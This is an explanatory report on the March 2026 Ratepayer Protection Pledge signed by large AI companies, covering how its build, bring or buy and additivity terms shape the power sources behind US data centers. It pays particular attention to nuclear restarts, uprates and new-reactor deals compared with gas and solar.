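# Effects of the 2026 Ratepayer Protection Pledge on the energy sources powering US AI data centers

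## What the pledge says about power supply

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March 2026. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their US data centers and to pay its full cost, so that ratepayers (the households and businesses that buy electricity from a utility at regulated rates) would not have to. Governors, utilities, electric cooperatives and data center developers added their names in July 2026.

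Data centers that train and run AI models need far more electricity than earlier ones did. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* cites estimates from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body, that US data centers consumed 177 to 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 4 to 5% of national demand. EPRI projects that they will consume 380 to 793 terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

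Much of the political trouble comes from how American utilities charge their customers. As the Kleinman Center explains in *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, a utility spreads the cost of new plants and lines over all its customers, so a household can help pay for equipment the utility built for a data center. Wholesale prices also rise when demand grows faster than supply. In PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states plus Washington, D.C., the benchmark price of capacity rose by 833% between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years, and forecasts of data center demand contributed to the increase.

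### From the announcement to the signing

President Donald Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. He told Congress that technology companies had an obligation to provide for their own power needs and "can build their own power plants as part of their factory" (White House, 2026). His reason was that the country's old grid could never carry the amount of electricity AI needed.

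Eight days later the companies sent senior people to sign. The White House transcript, *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), lists Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services, Ruth Porat of Google, Dina Powell McCormick of Meta, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Brad Lightcap of OpenAI, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle and, for xAI, SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell. Anthropic was absent. On 11 February it had published its own promise to procure new generation to match its demand and to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers require.

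Trump signed the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* at the same event. One of its two operative clauses declares the pledge to be national policy, and the other records that seven companies had accepted the pledge's terms. Neither clause assigns a task to a federal agency or imposes a legal duty on a company.

The pledge itself is short. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the companies agree to:

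1. build, bring or buy the new generation and electricity that their new demand requires, pay its full cost and, where possible, add capacity for the wider public;
2. pay for all new power lines and other delivery upgrades that their data centers need;
3. negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity;
4. hire and train people in the communities where they build;
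5. coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available when power is scarce.

The local hiring promise has little to do with energy sources. The other four are all relevant to some degree, but explaining how requires a few terms from the electricity business.

### Capacity, energy and connections

Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is what the plant produces over time, measured in megawatt-hours or, for whole industries, terawatt-hours (TWh). Bates White's *Balancing the Load* (2025) puts the average American household's demand at about 1.2 kilowatts, so 1 GW can supply roughly 833,000 households at once. A plant producing 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year generates 8.76 TWh. EPRI's estimate for data centers in 2024 therefore equals a constant draw of 20 to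 22 GW, and its range for 2030 equals 43 to 91 GW.

A power plant's capacity factor is its actual yearly output divided by what it would produce at full capacity all year. A 1 GW nuclear plant with a capacity factor of 90% generates about 7.9 TWh a year, while a 1 GW solar farm at 25% generates about 2.2 TWh. A company would need about 3.6 GW of solar panels to match the reactor's yearly energy, and it would still need batteries or another plant at night. Baseload plants are those that operators intend to run steadily day and night, chiefly nuclear, coal and some gas. Baseload comes up often in arguments about data centers because they also run day and night.

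Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed to join a plant or a large customer to the public grid. According to Power Magazine, the estimated wait to connect new capacity in ERCOT, the grid that covers most of Texas, is five to seven years, and this wait has driven much of Oracle's interest in generating power on site. Such generation is called behind-the-meter because it sits on the customer's side of the utility meter and serves the site directly. A behind-the-meter site may still have a grid connection and draw on it when its own plant is down. An off-grid site has no connection to the public grid, at least at the start, so it needs its own spare equipment.

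### Build, bring or buy

The signed text does not define "build", "bring" or "buy", but the three verbs correspond fairly well to arrangements that already existed in the industry.

A company that builds its own supply puts up a power plant for its data center, usually next to it. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* gives the example of Crusoe, a developer that powers a 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, entirely from its own on-site gas generation and batteries. The company controls the schedule and can avoid the interconnection queue, but it also has to finance and run a power station.

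To "bring" power is to get a new plant onto the public grid alongside a data center that draws from the grid. The word has a semi-official meaning in PJM, whose *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* encouraged "Bring Your Own New Generation" in January 2026. Under this approach, a utility, a large customer or a state adds new supply to offset the new demand, which lowers the risk that the operator will cut off that demand in a shortage. In a small example outside PJM, Oracle and the developer Vantage are arranging dedicated solar farms and batteries in Wisconsin through the utility group WEC Energy, at a rate meant to keep other customers from paying for them.

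PJM's method of counting capacity can influence the choice of fuel without specifying one. The grid operator credits a plant for only part of its capacity, based on its effective load-carrying capability, which is roughly the share the grid can count on when supply is tightest. A gas or nuclear plant generally earns more credit per gigawatt than a solar farm, so a company that offsets its demand with solar has to supply more capacity.

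Buying means contracting for the output of a plant that someone else owns, typically through a power purchase agreement lasting many years. Google's arrangement with the power company NextEra to restart the closed Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa is an example. The law firm McDermott points out in *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers* that the pledge's wording leaves unclear whether the supply must be on site or whether a virtual power purchase agreement would qualify. In a virtual agreement, the buyer and the plant's owner agree on a fixed price, and one pays the other the difference between that price and the market price. The buyer never takes delivery of the electricity.

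A company cannot always choose freely among these routes. *Bring, Buy, or Build?* (Simon, Josey and Thompson, 2026) explains that state law generally lets a customer own a plant that serves its own demand. But a dedicated plant of 500 MW or more can cost billions of dollars, and many developers would rather have an independent power producer own it. In states where one utility has the exclusive right to serve an area, a direct sale from that producer to the data center next door may count as unauthorized retail service. Going through the local utility may then carry the least legal risk, but it would involve the utility in choosing the plant.

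### What "additive" rules in and out

Under the first commitment, the power has to come from "new or otherwise additive power plants". Additive generation is supply that would not exist without the buyer. Suppose a region has 100 GW of plants and a peak demand of 95 GW, and a company opens 3 GW of data centers. If the company buys the output of an existing 3 GW plant, its contracts cover its own demand, but the region's spare capacity falls from 5 GW to 2 GW. If it pays for a new 3 GW plant instead, spare capacity stays at 5 GW.

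The plain reading therefore excludes power from a plant that is already running and would keep running anyway. The wording would seem not to count a deal like Amazon's contract with Talen Energy for output from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which predates the pledge. Federal regulators had worried about a related problem, in which an existing plant stops serving the grid to serve a data center beside it. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reports in *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission directed PJM to clarify that existing generators cannot withdraw capacity for this purpose until the transmission upgrades needed for reliability, made at the generator's expense, are in service.

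*State utility laws are the primary barrier*, by writers from the R Street Institute, argues that the companies conceded too much by accepting the exclusion, and that electricity law normally lets any customer contract with new or existing plants. It treats the concession as necessary to win public acceptance.

The signed text has no test for borderline cases of additive power. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* says that existing contracts with projects under construction, nuclear restarts and new gas plants may all arguably qualify. A restart fits easily because a closed plant supplies no power. A half-built plant is harder to classify because its owner might have finished it for another customer. An old coal plant that stays open past its planned closing date to supply a data center is harder still. Its power is additive in a sense, because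 it would disappear without the buyer, but no new plant has been built.

The pledge also doesn't specify how companies should match power supply to their consumption. A company could match its consumption hour by hour on the same regional grid, or it could match a year's total with solar power from another state. Both would add energy to the country's supply, but only hourly matching on the same grid would ensure that the data center's region has enough capacity on a windless winter evening. It would probably also lead to a different mix of power plants.

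### No fuel, and no date

The pledge does not specify a fuel. A gas turbine, a wind farm and a reactor are equally acceptable under the first commitment, provided the plant adds new supply and the company pays for it. The pledge also sets no emissions limit, no deadline for new supply to start up, and no penalty for a company that falls short. McDermott adds that the pledge does not specify how long the commitment lasts. Power Magazine found no sign of independent audits or of a set method for deciding whether a company has covered its costs, and it asked the industry whether megawatt obligations might follow.

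In the pledge, the companies promised nothing about coal or nuclear power. A fact sheet that the White House published alongside the pledge, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, mentions both only in a list of the administration's other energy policies, such as orders to speed up reactor approvals and action to keep 74 coal plants open.

Trump described the deal more narrowly than the document does. At the signing, he summed up the first commitment by saying that the companies were "going to be making their own electricity" and would not be taking power from the grid. He promised approvals within two weeks for gas and coal, with perhaps an extra week for nuclear, and said of wind, "We don't do wind in this, because it's a loser". The signed text does not exclude wind or require any company to leave the grid. Much of it would make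 little sense if every company did leave, because a company with no grid connection has no network upgrades to pay for and hardly needs a special rate from a utility.

Some of Trump's phrasing was closer to the pledge's text. In the same speech he said that the companies would "provide or pay for" their power, and in July he said that they would "fund or build" it. But he kept returning to the idea that companies would build their own plants, and he justified it with very large forecasts. In July he said that AI needed more than double the electricity the country now produces. Even in EPRI's highest scenario, data centers reach 17% of national consumption in 2030.

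### Paying for power that nobody uses

The promise to pay whether or not the electricity is used, known as a take-or-pay term, can affect which plants get built. A hypothetical 500 MW plant costs $110 million a year to own, before fuel. If a data center uses everything the plant can produce, about 4.4 TWh a year, ownership costs $25 per megawatt-hour. If the data center uses only half of that, the figure doubles to $50. Under ordinary rates, the utility could try to recover the shortfall from its other customers, but a take-or-pay term requires the data center company to cover it.

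A guarantee of this kind helps most with plants that are expensive to build but cheap to run, especially nuclear plants, because lenders want to know that somebody will still be paying in twenty years. PJM's capacity market, by contrast, pays plants for one year at a time, three years ahead. In its January letter, PJM's board said that many projects with signed interconnection agreements were not moving quickly to construction despite historically high prices, and attributed this partly to the lack of longer contracts.

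The same promise can also have the opposite effect, because a company that must pay for idle plants has a reason to prefer equipment that it can install in stages, move or resell, such as small gas turbines and batteries. Much depends on the length of the contract, which the pledge leaves to negotiation. Some signatories already used similar terms. Google's framework for large customers, for example, includes long binding contracts, minimum payments and collateral posted in advance. McDermott also questions how much a company would pay a utility if most of its power came from behind the meter.

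### Lending backup generators

Data centers keep backup generators, usually diesel, in case their normal supply fails. Under the fifth commitment, the companies are to make these generators available to the grid when power is scarce. A data center can run on its generators instead of the grid, which frees power for other customers, or it can send electricity to the grid, which requires a suitable connection and permission to export.

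In January, PJM's board called it reasonable for large customers to switch to backup generators, or cut their demand, for a limited number of hours a year to prevent a wider outage. In a July letter with the same title, *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the board built on this idea by proposing an "Interim Resource Adequacy Service" for new large customers that do not bring enough supply of their own. Companies therefore have a reason to bring a power plant, since they can expect to run their backup generators less often if they do.

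McDermott sees a tension between lending backup power and supplying oneself behind the meter, since lending requires a grid connection. The tension is greatest for an off-grid campus, which draws no grid power that it could give up and has no line for sending power out. At a grid-connected site, the commitment favors equipment that can start on command, including batteries as well as engines. Shotwell promised at the signing to expand xAI's battery installation near Memphis until it could provide backup power for the whole city. Google offers a way to help without a generator, by moving computing work elsewhere during extreme weather. The commitment applies only "whenever possible," so each company can judge how much it can do.

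### The July extension

On 23 July 2026, at the Environmental Protection Agency, Trump announced a much longer list of signatories. Counts from that day vary. The White House release lists more than 200 additional signatories, while Trump put the total at more than 220 (*President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA*, 2026, a transcript published by Senate Democrats). *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (Boak and Daly, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the White House's breakdown as 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 developers. The two breakdowns roughly agree if most of the companies that the Associated Press did not categorize are cooperatives, which also sell electricity.

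The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*, an undated page about the pledge, gives a higher total of more than 300 organizations, which together cover about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses and serve areas with 263 million people. The 80% describes the signatories' reach, not how much new supply anyone has promised. The total also somewhat overstates the number of independent signatories, because the list includes American Electric Power along with several of its subsidiaries, such as AEP Ohio, AEP Texas and Appalachian Power, and trade associations whose members signed separately.

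The governors of Texas, Georgia, Ohio and Louisiana, which all have large data center projects, signed the pledge. Virginia's governor did not sign it. Virginia is the only state where data centers already use more than a fifth of the electricity.

The July version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* keeps the five commitments from March and leaves the choice of fuel as open as before. In an addendum, 23 governors promise to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". A governor can support a new rate or a permit but does not usually buy power. A utility that owns plants often decides, with its state regulator, what to build for a data center on its grid, so its signature affects the choice of fuel more directly than a governor's.

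## Nuclear power: Larry Bell's forecast and the reactor deals

In March 2026 Larry Bell forecast that the pledge would spur investment in baseload plants and nuclear power. Bell, a columnist who founded a center for space architecture at the University of Houston, was writing for the Committee for a Constructive Tomorrow (CFACT). CFACT is a Washington nonprofit that has advocated free-market approaches to environmental issues since 1985 and rejects the scientific consensus on climate change.

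The baseload part of Bell's forecast is much easier to satisfy than the nuclear part. A gas plant that runs day and night is a baseload plant, so building many such plants would fulfill that part without any new reactors. Coal could also contribute. The Kleinman Center notes that owners are refurbishing several decades-old coal plants they had planned to retire.

Some of the pledge's other supporters focused less on nuclear power. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank set up by former officials of Trump's first administration, welcomed the pledge the day after the signing. Ted Ellis, in *AFPI Responds to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), named natural gas, uranium and coal as abundant American fuels that could power the companies' technologies, but did not predict which the companies would choose. A later report from the institute, *Powering America’s Future with Affordable,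 Reliable Electricity*, calls for more "reliable domestic energy production" and for large new customers to build, bring or buy their own supply.

The argument that the pledge will lead to new reactors has four steps: data centers need steady power, the companies behind them are rich enough to sign very long contracts, such contracts allow developers to finance reactors, and the pledge makes these contracts more likely. Each step has some merit, but the later ones are weaker.

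### Does steady demand call for reactors?

Supporters of the administration's energy policy have focused mostly on the first step. In *Meta’s nuclear bet an endorsement of Trump’s energy vision*, Anthony Watts and H. Sterling Burnett argue that Meta's data centers use as much electricity as small cities and can't tolerate a disruption whenever the wind drops. Frank Lasee similarly contrasts nuclear plants with "intermittent wind and solar" in *Trump’s Path to Energy Dominance* (2026), published in PJ Media shortly before the companies signed the pledge.

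People who doubt the rest of the argument accept that nuclear power can supply large amounts of electricity around the clock while letting companies keep their public climate commitments. John Pendleton and Mackenzie Schuessler surveyed the technology companies' nuclear deals for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. *Beyond the Hype* (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026) describes nuclear power as one of the few sources that can do both.

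The main objection is that the steady supply a data center needs doesn't have to come from a plant that runs steadily. A grid combines many plants and keeps others in reserve. Fortune's *Trump says he will make tech firms pay for power* (2026) gives this as one reason companies often prefer a grid connection, along with rates that can be lower than the cost of generating on site. A data center supplied by a reactor also needs backup from other plants, because the operator has to shut the reactor down for some weeks every year or two to refuel.

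A hypothetical data center draws a constant 100 MW. Solar panels with a capacity factor of 25% would match its yearly consumption if the company installed 400 MW of them. The company would also need 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour winter night. If three overcast days cut the panels' output to a quarter of the average, the shortfall would be 5,400 megawatt-hours. Covering it would take nearly four times as much storage, and the company would rarely use the extra batteries. An all-solar supply is expensive because it has to cover the few worst days of the year, when a plant that can run in any weather is valuable.

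That plant could just as well burn gas. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, calls natural gas "currently the fuel of choice" and says small reactors and restarts of closed nuclear plants are only under consideration. Companies that need only steady power will usually choose whichever plant is cheaper or quicker to build. Nuclear power's clearest advantage over gas is that a reactor emits no carbon dioxide while running. The nuclear part of the forecast therefore depends a good deal on companies sticking to their climate targets, even though CFACT, which published the forecast, is critical of climate policy.

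### Who can sign for twenty years?

The second step seems well supported at first. Pendleton and Schuessler report that the hyperscalers spent $443 billion on data centers in 2025 and expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Few other private buyers could credibly promise to pay for a plant's output into the 2040s, and Meta and Microsoft have both signed twenty-year agreements.

The same spending gives them a reason to be careful. Companies that used to pay for construction out of their earnings now borrow heavily to build data centers, which leaves less money for long-term investments. Nobody knows how much power AI will need in 2040, since demand could fall short of expectations or chips could become much more efficient. Reactors also carry risks that no contract price covers. A serious accident anywhere in the world could turn public opinion against nuclear power within days,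 and the United States has no permanent repository for spent fuel, which now sits at 79 temporary sites in 39 states.

A power purchase agreement partly addresses this objection because the buyer usually pays only for the power the plant delivers, and so pays nothing during construction. This explains why, across the deals, the technology companies prefer to buy power from nuclear plants rather than own them. In 2024, Microsoft ruled out owning or operating any power plants.

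Pendleton and Schuessler put the combined capacity of the nuclear deals at up to 13 GW as of June 2026. The table below lists the main ones and adds Google's agreement to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The last column compares each deal with the pledge's requirement that power come from "new or otherwise additive" plants. An uprate is an increase in the output of an existing reactor.

| Buyer and plant | Signed | Capacity | Expected service | Status in mid-2026 | Additive? |
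|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | September 2024 | 835 MW | 2027 | Restoration under way; approvals needed | Yes, a restart |
| Google: Duane Arnold, Iowa | October 2025 | About 600 MW | Early 2029 | Closed; restart planned | Yes, a restart |
| Amazon: Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | June 2025 | 1.9 GW | Full delivery by 2032 | Running | No |
| Meta: Clinton, Illinois | 2025 | 1,121 MW | Already in service | Running; owner dropped plan to close it | Arguable |
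| Meta: Vistra plants, Ohio and Pennsylvania | January 2026 | 2,176 MW running, 433 MW of uprates | Uprates by the early 2030s | Approvals needed | Uprates only |
| Google: Kairos reactors | 2024 | 50 MW at first, 500 MW in all | 2030, then 2035 | Construction permits in hand for the first units | Yes, if built |
| Google: three Elementl sites | 2025 | 1.8 GW | 2035 | No reactor design chosen | Yes, if built |
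| Amazon: X-energy reactors, Washington State | 2024 | 320 MW at first, almost 1 GW later | 2030s | Construction expected to start by 2030 | Yes, if built |
| Meta: TerraPower reactors | January 2026 | Up to 2.8 GW | 2032 to 2035 | Early development | Yes, if built |
| Meta: Oklo reactors, Ohio | January 2026 | 1.2 GW | Full capacity by 2034 | Early development | Yes, if built |

Every agreement in the table predates the pledge. The most recent ones, Meta's, came about two months before the signing.

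### Restarting closed plants

Of the reactor deals, Microsoft's agreement with the power company Constellation is the closest to adding new electricity to the grid. Constellation is restarting Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which it closed in 2019 because the unit was losing money. The 1979 accident happened in the neighboring Unit 2 and did not damage Unit 1, which ran safely until 2019. Constellation now calls the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft will buy all of its output for twenty years, and the electricity will go into the PJM grid, where it can offset the demand of Microsoft's data centers in the region.

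Constellation plans to spend about $1.6 billion on the restart, with a $1 billion federal loan. That is roughly $1,900 per kilowatt of capacity, which is cheap for a nuclear plant because the reactor and its buildings already exist. The company still has to renew major systems and obtain a license and a grid connection, which Pendleton and Schuessler expected to take about three years from the start. The 2027 date leaves little room for delay.

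Google's agreement with NextEra to restart the Duane Arnold reactor, which closed in 2020, is similar. Both restarts easily pass the additive test. A restart can help one company meet its promise, but the industry cannot repeat it many times because very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to reopen.

### Buying from plants that already run

Amazon has made the largest purchase from a single running plant, a deal to buy 1.9 GW until 2042 from Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant. Amazon had bought a data center campus next to the plant from Talen and proposed to take power directly from the reactors. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the interconnection agreement this required, partly because of the risk that costs would shift to other customers. In June 2025 Amazon and Talen presented the current deal, which sends the power through the public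 grid and doesn't need the commission's approval.

The new arrangement deals with the complaint about grid costs but adds no generation. Amazon and Talen have discussed adding generation at the site with small modular reactors (SMRs, reactors of up to about 300 MW designed to be built largely in factories), but they have not disclosed specific plans.

Meta's deal at Clinton is harder to judge. Constellation had planned to close the plant in 2027 because it made too little money, but Meta's twenty-year commitment persuaded the company to keep it open and renew its license. The deal is therefore "additive" in the wider sense, because it preserves 1,121 MW that the region would otherwise have lost. Meta buys only clean energy credits, certificates that let it count the plant's carbon-free output toward its climate target, while the electricity still goes to the regional market. A strict reader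 of the pledge could object that Meta has neither brought a new plant nor bought any power.

Meta signed with Vistra for about 2.6 GW. The Vistra plants are already running, although Lasee's article describes Meta's January agreements as including restarts. Only the 433 MW of uprates, about a sixth of the total, is plainly new capacity. Vistra needs regulators to approve both the uprates and longer operating lives for the reactors. If a reactor would have closed without Meta's money, extending its life adds capacity from the year it would have closed. Power prices in PJM have risen so fast that nobody can say with much confidence what Vistra would have done without the contract.

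### Reactors that nobody has built yet

Google's work with Kairos Power begins with Hermes 2, a 50 MW molten-salt-cooled reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, will buy the electricity and feed it into the grid that serves Google's data centers in Tennessee and Alabama. Kairos expects the reactor to start in 2030 and hopes to have 500 MW of reactors running by 2035. The project's first phase is smaller than those of the other new-reactor deals, and the project is one of the most advanced because it has a site, a buyer, and permission to build.

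Amazon has gone further than the others in investing its own money in a reactor company. It joined a $500 million funding round for X-energy in 2024, and a second round raised the total to $700 million. X-energy, Amazon and the public utility Energy Northwest plan four 80 MW reactors near Richland, Washington. They expect to start construction by 2030, so the reactors cannot produce power until some years after that. X-energy aims for more than 5 GW by 2039. In August 2025, it and Amazon joined two South Korean companies in seeking up to $50 billion of investment for reactors and their suppliers, but none of that money has been committed.

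Google also has an agreement with the developer Elementl for three sites of 600 MW each. Elementl will choose the reactor type later, so 1.8 GW of the 13 GW total has no design and therefore no firm price. Preparing the sites first could save time, since finding and licensing a site is slow.

Meta's agreements with TerraPower and Oklo are together the largest of the reactor deals. TerraPower, co-founded by Bill Gates, designs Natrium, a 345 MW reactor that is cooled by liquid sodium and stores heat in molten salt. Meta has agreed to support two of them, with delivery as early as 2032, and has rights to the energy from up to six more by 2035. All eight would total about 2.8 GW, but the first two account for only 690 MW. Meta's agreement with Oklo calls for a 1.2 GW campus in Pike County, Ohio. Oklo has never put a reactor into commercial operation, and it would have to build sixteen 75 MW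 reactors by 2034 to reach that capacity.

Both designs also need unusual fuel. TerraPower's reactors use uranium enriched well beyond what ordinary plants need, and Oklo plans to reprocess spent fuel from existing plants. Pendleton and Schuessler warn that reprocessing produces material usable in weapons and that the rules for making and moving the more enriched uranium are unfinished. A reactor could therefore be ready on time but have to wait for its fuel. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion to expand American enrichment.

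About 6.6 GW, or half of the 13 GW in the deals Carnegie surveyed, would come from reactors that nobody has built. Another 4.1 GW comes from plants that already run, and 1.1 GW comes from Clinton. The remaining 1.3 GW, roughly, is new supply from proven technology at existing sites, through the Three Mile Island restart and the Vistra uprates. Including Duane Arnold raises this new supply to about 1.9 GW.

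### What a contract does for a reactor's finances

The third step in the argument is that contracts like these make it possible to finance reactors. Existing plants provide good evidence for this. Constellation reversed its decision to close Clinton once it had Meta's commitment, and it began a project to reopen Three Mile Island Unit 1 once Microsoft had agreed to buy the output. In both cases the owner's main risk was a low power price, and the contract removed that risk.

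A new reactor may also cost far more than planned. A purchase contract helps less with this risk, although it can greatly reduce the cost of financing. For example, if a hypothetical 1 GW reactor costs $10 billion and its investors want a return of 8% a year, they need $800 million a year. That is about $101 for each of the 7.9 million megawatt-hours the plant generates annually, before fuel and wages. If a twenty-year contract with a rich buyer makes the investment safer, they might accept 6%, which lowers the figure to $76.

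If construction costs 50% more than planned, the plant costs $15 billion, and at 6% its investors need $900 million a year, or $114 per megawatt-hour. If the contract set the price assuming $76, the owner is short by $300 million every year. The buyer can still be relied on to pay, but only the agreed price, and only once the plant is running.

The most recent American example, the Vogtle plant in Georgia, gives investors reason to worry. Its owners finished two new reactors there in 2024, seven years late and many billions of dollars over budget. The owners include regulated utilities, which could pass a large share of the overrun on to their customers. The pledge is meant to prevent customers from bearing such costs for data centers, so somebody else would have to take the risk, and the technology companies have so far shown little wish to do so. Pendleton and Schuessler find that the companies'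 agreements with reactor developers generally involve modest capital, a site or an advance promise to buy power. These agreements do not amount to the "order book" that a manufacturer would need before building a reactor factory.

Developers can reasonably reply that early commitments can help a young company raise money from others, even if they don't pay for a whole plant. Meta says its agreements give TerraPower and Oklo the "business certainty" to raise capital, and X-energy has raised a substantial sum with Amazon as an anchor investor. Microsoft, Google and the steelmaker Nucor have tried pooling their demand so that a developer can plan on several customers. If a design works, later reactors may be much cheaper than the first. But someone has to pay for the first, and SMRs lack much of their supposed cost advantage until manufacturers produce them in volume.

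The federal government has offered to take on part of this risk. It has lent money for restarts, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said nuclear power will be the largest use of his department's loan funds. The government has also announced an $80 billion partnership with Westinghouse to build large reactors. If these plants go ahead, federal money will have been at least as important as the technology companies' contracts in making them possible.

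### Permits and test reactors

Licensing has moved faster than many people expected. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave TerraPower a permit to build its first Natrium plant, in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Calpine Solutions' *Regulatory Bulletin* (2026) describes it as the commission's first construction permit for a commercial reactor in nearly ten years. Kairos already had construction permits, but for demonstration reactors.

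TerraPower's permit is relevant to Meta because it shows that a new type of reactor can get through the commission's review. It doesn't cover any of Meta's eight units, which need their own sites and permits, and TerraPower will need a separate license to operate the Wyoming plant. TerraPower will also have little time to learn from building that plant before Meta's earliest date of 2032.

A May 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months, and in March 2026 the commission completed rules for advanced designs. It finished more than 700 licensing actions in 2025, most of them ahead of schedule, even as it lost staff. Critics quoted in Carnegie's survey fear that the staff cuts could harm safety. For a company choosing a power source, faster reviews remove some of the delay, but not the time needed to build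 factories that don't exist yet.

Trump had directed the Department of Energy to get at least three advanced test reactors started by 4 July 2026. Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics met the deadline. All four reactors went critical, meaning that each sustained a nuclear chain reaction. Aalo's chief executive, Matt Loszak, told Trump at the White House on 24 July that his company's reactor went critical at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Announces Plans to Expand U.S. Nuclear Power Capacity* (2026), a transcript of the event, also records science adviser Michael Kratsios saying that no new privately funded design had gone critical since 1974.

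This is strong evidence that small companies can now build and start an experimental reactor quickly. But a test reactor can sustain a chain reaction at very low power without generating electricity, and its designers have yet to show that it can run for years at a price customers will pay.

Aalo's plans are the most relevant to the pledge. Loszak said that the company's target market was data centers and that it was making a product for "bring your own power" customers. Aalo planned to raise $1 billion during the year and move into a million-square-foot factory. Antares is targeting other customers, starting with military bases, where it hopes to install reactors before 2028.

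The administration's larger plans will take much longer. Its May 2025 orders call for 5 GW of uprates at existing plants and for ten new large reactors to be under construction by 2030. The long-term goal is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050. That would require adding an average of 12.5 GW every year from 2026, nearly as much as Carnegie's total for all the technology companies' deals. Even if the government meets its 2030 target exactly, the ten large reactors will still be under construction then and will not be supplying any data center.

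### How much can start before 2030?

The data centers will arrive sooner. Francisco Camacho reports in *Pressure grows for nuclear power to get steel in the ground* (2026) that technology companies were already signing electricity contracts in March for the first huge wave of new data centers, due in 2028. He quotes Landon Derentz of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, who was ready to "write the obituary for nuclear in a year" if developers could not start building.

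Of the deals in the table, only the two restarts, totaling about 1.4 GW, are due to add a whole plant to the grid before 2030. Hermes 2 is targeted for 2030 and would add only 50 MW. The Vistra uprates could arrive in stages, and if all of them came early, the total would be about 1.9 GW.

Gas developers planned to add 6.3 GW in 2026, according to federal Energy Information Administration figures that Pendleton and Schuessler cite. That is more than four times the capacity of the two restarts. The gap in energy generated is smaller because reactors run more of the time. The restarts would generate about 11 TWh a year at a capacity factor of 90%, while the gas plants would generate 22 TWh even at an average of only 40%.

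The comparison is rough because the gas figure includes plants for every kind of customer, and some of those plants will probably be delayed to later years. It also leaves out everything due from 2027 to 2029, so the true gap is very likely wider. Georgia regulators alone have approved up to 6 GW of combined-cycle gas plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to make more electricity, for service by 2031. In April 2025, the research group RMI counted 94 GW of gas in utilities' plans nationwide through 2035.

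Nearly four-fifths of the nuclear capacity under contract comes from reactors that were supplying the grid before the deals were signed. The contracts cover up to 6.6 GW, slightly more than the year's gas, when Susquehanna, Clinton and the running Vistra reactors are added to the two restarts. Amazon will not take its full share of Susquehanna's output until as late as 2032. The 6.6 GW total shows how much nuclear electricity the companies can claim, but very little about how much more power there will be.

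Pendleton and Schuessler point out that developers planned 43.4 GW of large solar farms for 2026, more than three times the 13 GW that all the nuclear deals could provide by the mid-2030s. These capacity figures overstate solar's advantage in energy. At a capacity factor of 25%, the solar farms would generate about 95 TWh a year, roughly the same as the 102 TWh that Carnegie estimates for the nuclear deals. The solar farms would start supplying that energy many years earlier, but they would not generate power at night.

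Nuclear power could still matter a good deal after 2030. The 102 TWh would cover a little over 18% of the 560 TWh a year in Carnegie's middle projection for data center demand through 2035. Reaching that share would require every project to succeed, and the total includes plants that already run.

Some of the pledge's supporters have noticed the timing problem. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's Big Tech pledge is a great first step* calls new nuclear and gas plants essential but says that they "take years to build", and recommends home batteries, which installers can put in within days. Reactors take longer than gas plants, and developers have usually needed ten to fifteen years to take one from first plans to operation.

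### What the pledge adds

Bell's forecast depends on the last step, because the first three would hold even if the companies had never made the pledge. The best argument for the last step is the pledge's use of the word "additive". Before the pledge, a company that wanted nuclear power could buy it from a running plant, as Amazon did at Susquehanna. If the company takes the pledge's wording seriously, its next purchase should come from a restart, an uprate or a new reactor. The pledge's take-or-pay promise also suits reactors.

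Legal Insurrection's *Trump Hosts Tech Company Roundtable to Promote ‘Ratepayer Protection Pledge’* (2026) suggests that the pledge could also affect energy sources through companies' choice of location. A company that has to provide its own power plant will prefer a state that welcomes power producers, so states that "embrace nuclear, natural gas, and other proven energy sources" should attract the investment. This is plausible, but it is a better explanation of where a company might build than of what it would build, since a state that welcomes both nuclear and gas leaves the company free to choose whichever is faster.

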